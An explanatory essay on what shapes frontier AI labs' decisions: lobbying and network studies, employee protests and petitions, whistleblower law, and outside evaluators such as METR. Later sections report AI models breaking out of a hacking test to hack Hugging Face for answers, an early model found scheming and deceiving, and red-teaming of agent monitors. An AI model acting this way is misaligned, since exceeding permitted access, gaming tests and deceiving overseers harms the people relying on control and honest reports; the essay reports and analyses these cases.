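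Clients paid for both connections and expertise, but more for connections. A lobbying contract was worth about 8 to 10% more if the team included someone connected to a politician who worked on the issue, and about 3 to 5% more if it included a specialist. In estimates of individual lobbyists' value, specialists earned no premium. Specialists were more likely than other lobbyists to have ties to politicians of the opposite party. But specialists from the opposite party made up only 7.6% of the lobbyists connected to a typical politician, while non-specialists from the politician's own party made up 59%. An outside expert can therefore get a hearing without sharing the listener's politics, but this is less common.

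Unlike those two studies, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) observed the meetings themselves, in a field experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013 the group asked 191 congressional offices to meet about a dozen of its local members. All the members had donated to political campaigns, but the group revealed this only to offices picked at random. The email to the other offices called the members "concerned constituents". The invitations differed by only a few words.

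| Most senior person the group met | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 2.4% of offices | 12.5% of offices |
| Any senior official | 5.5% of offices | 18.8% of offices |

Because the group chose the offices at random, the difference must come from the description. The counts are small (eight of 64 offices, or 12.5%, against three of 127, or 2.4%), but Kalla and Broockman calculated that a gap that large would appear by chance less than once in a hundred trials.

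The donors had access, but the experiment could not show whether they had influence. Only nine legislators co-sponsored the bill during the study, the same share of each group, and some offices that never answered the email backed it anyway. The experiment also concerned donations, which are only loosely comparable to friendship. Its most useful lesson for AI labs is that a few words identifying the visitors as people worth knowing were enough to get them access. A mutual friend's introduction probably works at least as well.

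### How thin ties slow an argument down

Access also affects how fast an opinion travels. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot set out a simple model in which people repeatedly talk to one another and take a weighted average of what they hear:

new opinion = (weight on self × own opinion) + (weight on friends × friends' opinion) + (weight on outsiders × outsiders' opinion)

The weights add up to 1 and stay the same from one round of conversation to the next. The example below uses invented numbers and does not describe a real company.

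Suppose a lab is about to release a model, and support for delaying it runs from 0 (none) to 100 (full). The chief executive starts at 20, her friends at 30 and a group of outsiders at 90. She gives her own view a weight of 0.4, her friends' 0.5 and the outsiders' 0.1. After one round of averaging, her support is 0.4 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.1 × 90 = 32. If she instead gave her friends' and the outsiders' views 0.3 each, it would be 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.3 × 90 = 44.

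For later rounds, assume that the friends weigh their own view and the chief executive's equally, and that the outsiders never change their minds.

| Round | Chief executive's support, outsiders weighted 0.1 | Chief executive's support, outsiders weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 34 | 52 |
| 4 | 39 | 63 |
| 6 | 44 | 71 |
| 10 | 52 | 81 |

With the thin tie, she needs six rounds to move as far as she does in one round with the stronger tie. One reason is that her friends talk only to her and to each other, so her doubts pull them down from 30 to 25 in the first round. They then pass that lower figure back to her.

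In both cases she ends up close to 90 if the conversations go on long enough. After the first few rounds, each round with the thin tie leaves about 95% of the remaining gap, so the gap halves about every 14 rounds. With the stronger tie, each round leaves about 84%, so the gap halves about every 4 rounds. (These percentages are the largest eigenvalues of the two-by-two matrix of weights that she and her friends give to themselves and each other.)

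A thin tie only delays the outsiders' influence, but the delay can be decisive if the lab acts quickly. Suppose the chief executive will postpone the release once her support reaches 50, she has one round of conversation a week, and the release is six weeks away. If she gives the outsiders a weight of 0.3, she postpones the release in the second week. If she gives them 0.1, her support would not reach 50 until the ninth week, three weeks after the release.

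*How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics* (Golub and Jackson, 2011) proves a general version of this result for large networks. When people average the opinions around them, society takes longer to agree the more its members associate with people like themselves, and each further increase in separation slows agreement by more than the last. Above a low minimum, adding more friendships makes almost no difference if the mix stays the same. A lab leader who goes to twice as many parties but meets the same sort of people at each would hear outside opinions hardly any sooner.

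Golub and Jackson contrasted this with contagion, in which a single contact is enough to pass something on. Contagion speeds up as people gain more contacts of any kind, and homophily does not slow it. A rumour about a security breach might spread this way and reach every lab within hours, while a view about how cautious to be has to overcome the opinions each person already hears. They also showed that conversation can temporarily make a group's decision worse. If a minority holds most of the evidence for the better policy, the majority may talk among themselves first, settle on the worse policy and vote for it. Conversations between the groups correct the mistake only later.

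Real people do not average opinions as mechanically as they do in the model. A single striking demonstration can quickly change someone's mind, and a chief executive may start to listen more closely to an outsider who keeps being right. Influence in the model also does not depend on who is correct, so a strong tie to misguided outsiders would spread their error just as quickly.

### Did the friend persuade, or already agree?

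Two friends who hold the same view may have persuaded each other, or they may have become friends because they already agreed. Researchers call the second possibility selection. Kalla and Broockman explain how it has made it hard to study the effect of political donations. Interest groups tend to donate to politicians who share their aims, and politicians like meeting people who agree with them, so donors would get more meetings even if their donations had no effect. Donations may also look useless when they do work, if groups give most to the politicians who are hardest to win over.

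A third explanation is that the friends went through the same experience without influencing each other. Researchers who worked together at OpenAI, for instance, saw the same models improve and may have drawn the same conclusions separately.

In *The Dynamics of Networks and Homophily* (2022), Jackson, Nei and colleagues followed friendships and study partnerships among university students for several years, which let them see whether friends became more alike. Friends resembled each other somewhat in traits that can change, such as attitudes to risk, altruism and study habits, but the study found little evidence that they grew more similar over time. These students' tendency to choose similar friends therefore explains the resemblance better than persuasion does. However, an attitude to risk may be harder to shift than an opinion about a particular policy, and students have less at stake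 than executives do.

Shue's study provides the strongest evidence for persuasion and is also the closest to the situation of lab leaders. Harvard Business School began randomly assigning new students to sections with the class of 1949. Students take all their first-year courses with their section and often stay close to it afterwards. Shue tracked graduates who became top executives at large American companies and compared those from the same section with those from different sections of the same class. Because the school assigned the sections, students could not have chosen to be with like-minded people.

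Executives from the same section went on to make more similar decisions, especially about their own pay and about buying other companies. Their pay and acquisitions varied about 10% less than those of classmates from different sections. Harvard classes hold reunions every five years, and Shue found that the similarity was more than twice as strong in the year after a reunion as in other years. A skilled professor who taught a whole section the same philosophy could have made its members more alike, but that would not explain why the similarity increased after reunions.

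Some of the influence had little to do with good advice. When a boom in one industry raised an executive's pay, the pay of section friends in distant industries also tended to rise, even after Shue controlled for the performance of the friends' own companies. Friends may have compared salaries and asked for more. The effect was modest, but it reached the top of large companies decades after graduation. It concerned pay and takeovers, which are far from questions of AI safety.

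Few settings offer a lottery like Harvard's. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) acknowledged that he could not prove cultural capture happens, because regulators' decisions always have several possible causes and data on their social lives are scarce. The same difficulty applies to AI labs, whose founders chose their own friends and colleagues. When Greg Brockman argued in 2016 for telling all Americans about AI, Dario Amodei and Karnofsky both had doubts, but their agreement does not show whether either had persuaded the other. A change of mind soon after a conversation would be better evidence. So would a shift in a lab's policy after a friendship ended for unrelated reasons, as a lobbyist's connection ends when a senator retires.

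## What can a lab's own employees change?

Employees can reach a lab's leaders directly because they share offices and internal message channels with them, and the most senior researchers help make the decisions. Staff can also refuse to do the work. Large groups of employees got Google in 2018 and OpenAI in 2023 to reverse important decisions. In 2026 more than 1,200 people at AI companies signed a joint statement, and one researcher's resignation became worldwide news, but the effects of both are less clear.

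### Why labs listen to their staff

Few people know how to train the largest models, and they learn much of it on the job, which helps to explain the $100 million pay offers. California law also helps to explain them, because its courts will not enforce most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore leave one lab and start at another within days. British employers can use such contracts, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind, in London, had paid some departing researchers not to join rivals for up to a year.

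Employees also know things that outsiders can only guess, such as test results before a release and what executives say in private. A claim that a lab rushed a safety test is harder to dismiss when it comes from the person who ran the test.

Job candidates may also have some influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that when a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He wrote that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

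This is a plausible account of how staff preferences could change a rival lab, but it comes from the chief executive who benefits from it, and he did not name the practices or the rivals. Mowshowitz liked the idea but worried that candidates, knowing Anthropic hires for cultural fit, may praise its safety practices to get the job, which would give the rival a false impression of what researchers want.

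Staff may also be losing their leverage. The labs are trying to automate AI research, and a company whose models did most of its research would lose much less when a researcher resigned.

### Project Maven and the return of Sam Altman

In 2017 Google agreed to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI through Project Maven. Many employees learned of the contract only in early 2018. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel it, and about a dozen resigned. In June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. Days later Pichai published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

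The case that staff influenced this decision is strong. Google had planned to expand its military work, and no law or rival required it to stop. Gizmodo reported that Greene told employees at a meeting that the backlash had been terrible for the company. The contract was small, but Google gave up a chance at much larger ones.

The gains Google's employees made in 2018 did not last. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees over protests against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract. In February 2025 it dropped the weapons pledge from its principles. Google had laid off about 12,000 people in 2023, so its managers probably worried less about resignations than they had in 2018.

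Employees had a more dramatic success at OpenAI. After the directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and brought him back. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and Greg Brockman to run a new AI laboratory, and the signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all OpenAI employees. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed too. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

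If the directors had held firm, they might have been left with almost no staff. Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave credible because it would have kept the team together, whereas individual resignations would have scattered the staff among competitors. The offer also makes it impossible to separate what the employees achieved from what Microsoft and the other investors did, since all of them, and Altman, wanted the same outcome. The episode shows how much staff can do when they side with a popular chief executive, but it provides little evidence of what they could do against one.

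### Equity, secrecy and agreement

Staff at AI start-ups receive part of their pay in shares that they earn over several years, and they lose any unearned shares if they quit. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Many of the employees who signed the letter calling for his return surely believed in him, but they also had a financial reason to want him back.

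Once a lab is listed on the stock market, its employees can watch the share price each day and know what a public criticism might cost them and their colleagues. Once they can sell their shares, though, they can better afford to leave.

Confidentiality terms can silence employees even after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecast AI progress, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the terms, and OpenAI told former staff it would not enforce them. Two months later Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own exit agreements had contained similar terms, and said it would not enforce them either.

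On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to directors and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI had dropped its exit terms before the letter appeared, so that change was due to Vox's reporting and the anger it caused inside the company.

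Besides money and contracts, selection helps explain why staff rarely rebel. Labs tend to hire people who accept their basic strategy, and those who come to reject it usually leave. Employees can believe that the work is extremely dangerous and still do it if they are convinced that someone less careful would build powerful AI anyway. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining publicly that safety had taken second place to products. He then joined Anthropic. His move strengthened a rival's safety research, but OpenAI lost one of its most senior internal critics, as Hirschman's account of exit and voice would predict.

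### What the law protects

The Right to Warn signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and training a dangerous model may not be illegal.

The United States has no general federal law that protects private employees who report a danger to the public. Separate statutes cover particular subjects, such as workplace safety and securities fraud. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop staff from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A 2016 trade secrets law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. Anthropic's stock market listing also brought its employees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which forbids public companies from punishing staff who report suspected fraud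 against shareholders. An employee who thought Anthropic had misled investors about its safety practices could probably rely on that act.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect AI workers who report serious dangers to public safety, even if no law has been broken, and would stop employers from using contracts to remove that protection. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

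California went further with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists and must report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

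These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a problem while training models might not be covered. They also don't cover employees who take a concern to a journalist or post it online. California's older whistleblower law may still protect employees outside the safety teams, but only if they report a suspected breach of a law or regulation.

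### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026 employees of nearly a dozen companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a three-paragraph statement. They wrote that the leading labs believed they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

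A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers. Business Report's *AI's race to the future faces a new question* reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were already circulating the petition before its launch and shared it with colleagues at Google DeepMind.

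The signatories did not do all the organising themselves. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped them. The number of names rose from just over 1,100 on the first day to 1,224 by the time Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wrote about it the next day. He reproduced a count by Andrew Trask, who founded the privacy group OpenMined, that compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn:

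| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn profiles give only a rough estimate of staff numbers, but the differences are large enough that some error would not erase them. Meta employees signed in substantial numbers, while xAI was the only conspicuous absence. At the three companies in the table, about 96% of staff had not signed by that evening. Many may never have seen the petition, so not signing does not mean they opposed it.

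Senior people signed the petition more often than junior ones. The signatories included Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory. Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI was more guarded in its endorsement, saying it expected the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hoped to help the government develop the means to do so. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

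The statement was hardly a revolt, since so many executives signed it. It was addressed to the government and contained no demands on employers, so a company could endorse it without changing any plan. This was partly deliberate. Mowshowitz admired the organisers for avoiding the word "pause" and for separating preparing to slow down from slowing down, because people with very different views could then sign. He would have been more explicit about the danger of human extinction.

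The wording was broad enough for people with different views to sign, as their comments on the website show. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote of a "deadly race" that companies had to coordinate to slow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely hard and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted labs to begin designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

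He also valued the statement because it helped establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. A researcher who privately fears that AI is moving too fast may keep quiet if she thinks she is alone. After July, she could look up the names of hundreds of colleagues who shared at least part of her worry, which may have made it easier for staff to speak up in September.

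### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining, announced on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. In seven posts on X he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives were more frightened in private than they admitted to journalists.

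Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped what was at stake. People at Anthropic understood it well, he thought, but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and did not think a private company should take it on everyone's behalf. He was hopeful that American labs could agree to pace themselves, but feared that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes his posts at length.

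More than 100 million people had seen Coxon's posts by the next morning, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). By 13 September the first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation two years earlier. *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, attributes much of the difference to the people who replied. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade as more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Hubinger was still in his job when he wrote this, as Stanciuc stressed in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Two more Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account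 broadly accurate.

Sceptics pointed out that Coxon had spent little of his three years in the industry at Anthropic. Accounts of his time there range from six weeks to four months, and he reportedly left before earning any shares. He had also planned the publicity, and The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post. His short stay makes him a weaker witness to how Anthropic works, but it hardly affects the value of what Hubinger wrote, and planning an announcement doesn't make a claim less true. Hubinger's 10% is his own judgement of a probability that nobody can measure.

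### Amodei's essay

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that labs must slow the rate at which they make models more capable but does not propose that they stop training them. The essay proposes that each frontier lab give outside evaluators access like that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

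On 13 September he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He also said that Coxon was criticising the industry's pace and not Anthropic in particular, as Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reported. That is a generous reading, because Coxon's resignation accused Anthropic by name of acting irresponsibly.

Some rivals quickly gave their support. Altman agreed that labs needed to pace frontier development and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Neither endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted.

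Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, although his own chief AI scientist had signed the employees' July statement. He was responding to Amodei's proposal in September, not to that statement, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He wrote that every lab already had the responsibility, incentive and ability to move at a safe pace, and faced heavy liability if it caused harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, without asking anyone else to go first.

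It is doubtful that Coxon caused the essay, although the order of events suggests it. In June, before the statement or the resignation, Anthropic had said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", so executives there were discussing it before Coxon's posts, or at least not only because of them. Four days would also have been very little time to prepare a three-step plan and a commitment to open the company to evaluators.

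Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and agents had attacked Hugging Face, with milder incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He did not cite employee protests as a reason. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Now he argued that an extra year or two of studying those dangers would be worthwhile.

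A chief executive has little reason to credit a departing critic in public, so the essay's omission of Coxon is weak evidence that the resignation didn't influence him. It may well have affected when he published or how urgently he wrote. A draft dated August would show how much of the plan already existed.

The July statement is more likely to have influenced Amodei's language. He used its title phrase for his essay and linked to its website. But he had also signed the statement, and its organisers had chosen mild wording that executives could accept, so the leaders probably influenced the staff too. Coxon's demands went largely unmet. He wanted a temporary ban to be considered and the decision taken out of private hands. Amodei offered a slower pace that Anthropic would begin to set for itself. According to paddo, Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing".

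### A delay of six weeks

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing its next model. Pretraining had been due to begin that month, and Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Anthropic also built restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft and said it had fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

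Six weeks is a serious delay when the leading American labs are often only a few months apart, but it is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei had hoped to gain from a coordinated slowdown. The 100 employees are about 2% of Anthropic's staff, though their transfer probably has a disproportionate effect because they include senior researchers.

Outsiders cannot easily check what the company gave up. The planned November start comes from Anthropic's own announcement, and a lab might postpone training for other reasons, such as a late delivery of chips or a disappointing experiment. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could in principle compare the announcement with internal schedules. But Mowshowitz found that labs were giving evaluators less than the employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

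Anthropic may also have had commercial motives. When the first essay appeared, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that it was already winning the race it wanted to slow. An industry-wide slowdown would help the leader stay ahead. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but objected to letting the industry police itself. A reputation for caution could also please investors and customers, and the rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the announcement fits this motive. Yet a delay by Anthropic alone gives rivals time to catch up, so it is better evidence of sincere concern than the September essay was.

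Amodei could have become sincerely concerned from his own reading of the evidence, without any pressure from staff. The delay came 12 weeks after Coxon left, and Amodei attributed it to a higher safety standard. The best argument that employees contributed to the delay is indirect. Nearly a tenth of Anthropic's staff had signed the July statement, the company's head of alignment science had publicly said there was no adequate plan, and Amodei believes that researchers choose employers for their safety practices. He had good reason to worry about losing such people, but no public evidence so far shows that this worry delayed the model.

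## How much sway do safety researchers, funders and evaluators have?

Checking what Anthropic gave up by delaying its next model requires access to the company's internal records, and a few outside organisations now see some of them. These organisations belong to the AI safety community, the researchers, funders and groups mainly concerned with severe harm from advanced AI. Their staff work outside the labs, but many share friends, donors and former employers with people inside.

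### What labs and evaluators trade

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. It began inside a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, later one of Anthropic's first trustees, and became independent in 2023. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, studies how to use a model safely even if it might be working against its owners.

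An evaluator cannot study an unreleased model unless the lab provides access. Labs provide models, data and interviews in return for a judgement that outsiders have more reason to believe than the labs' own accounts of their precautions, because labs have products to sell. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about the model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

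Labs also get free expert criticism. According to METR's *Updates* page, a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood did the same at OpenAI that autumn.

In return, evaluators accept much secrecy. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

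### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

The most revealing exchange so far was METR's investigation, between 12 August and 29 October 2026, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lab employees had warned about such a speed-up in their July statement.

According to METR's list of what it saw, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and records crediting particular employees with particular advances. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, although the agreed scope excluded the most sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

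METR's main measure was an index that combines scores from many tests, which Anthropic had adapted from one by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. METR found that Anthropic's progress on the index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's own estimate for a recent model, Haiku 5.5, had been 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that the public had not seen.

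Labs have usually made faster progress by using more computing power, but METR was confident that growth in training compute had not accelerated. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's best guess that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, though METR stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered casually and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR had also seen such answers turn out to be wrong in its 2025 experiment, where experienced software developers took 19% longer on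 tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster.

The 1.9 figure could also be misleading, because the index covers tasks that are easy to mark and so may exaggerate progress on messier work, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR found no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the study and was not confident.

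### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything in it, while METR could say how much access it had received and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

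Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drove the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger that worried METR.

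This is a reasonable argument, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research would be useful to every rival. It also suited a company that was two weeks from selling shares to the public, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing text would have helped a competitor. METR's other work suggests that the subject affected how much was redacted. Its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

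Evaluators have since won better terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish, although Amodei had promised in September that there would be no editorial control. More than 200 researchers had signed a letter demanding that evaluators control their own findings. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations, and on 15 October it announced three tiers of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described:

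| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact; evaluators may dispute redactions publicly |
| Third, so far only METR | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Similar to the second tier |

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops and office space, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can redact only information in narrow, predefined categories. The November study began before this agreement and was separate from it, so its heavy redactions are not evidence of how the new terms will work. But much of what speeds up AI research may be close to the protected categories, and METR and Anthropic could easily disagree about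 what is protected.

### Findings the labs did not want

Evaluators have reached conclusions that labs probably did not want. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic published the advice when it launched the finished model, and said it had largely corrected the problem. Developers expect to fix early versions, so the advice probably did not stop a planned release.

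METR has criticised Anthropic's risk reports several times. In March 2026, METR (2026) found the evidence in a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear, but criticised parts of the report. In May, METR (2026) was harsher about another report, which it found did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR thought the staff survey Anthropic relied on had too few participants and poorly framed questions, and that the company had neglected the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

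Anthropic acknowledged in its next report, in August, that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read both the public version and a private one. In November it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not, Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

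The disagreement mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it already. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than to what it had observed in current models.

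The order of events is consistent with METR having influenced Anthropic's decision. But McCandlish had said on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic was already preparing its own analysis. The company might have reached the same decision without METR, particularly because lawyers were checking what it told investors. Even so, METR's findings would have made it much harder for Anthropic to say publicly that it was still below the threshold.

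### Who pays for the safety community

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder in the field. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and as part of the arrangement the foundation's leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Helen Toner, who had once worked for the foundation, joined the board in 2021 and voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. Few donors ever get a seat on a lab's board, but the grant was at most a distant cause of Toner's vote.

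Coefficient now spends large sums on organisations that study the labs. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists more than $34 million from Coefficient since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Open Philanthropy also helped Redwood and Apollo get started. METR's published list of supporters does not include Coefficient, but it ends with "many others". METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

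METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier labs, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the labs to run their models. One of its supporters, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommends grants mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. This shows how hard it is to find a rich donor who cares about AI safety and has no stake in a lab, but not that Tallinn has influenced METR's findings.

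Money from Anthropic's own staff could soon exceed all of this. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculated in March 2026 that, at the company's valuation of $380 billion, the pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion, or nearly ten times what Coefficient had given in its history. The figure predates the stock market listing, and nobody can force the founders to keep their promises. (Transformer itself gets most of its funding from Coefficient.)

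Anthropic's policy calls for reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led a rewrite of the policy in February 2026, acknowledged that many employees were socially part of the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" to potential reviewers. Rules on such donations vary. According to Transformer, Epoch accepts money from large labs, while the Center for AI Safety and the research groups FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on donations from lab employees.

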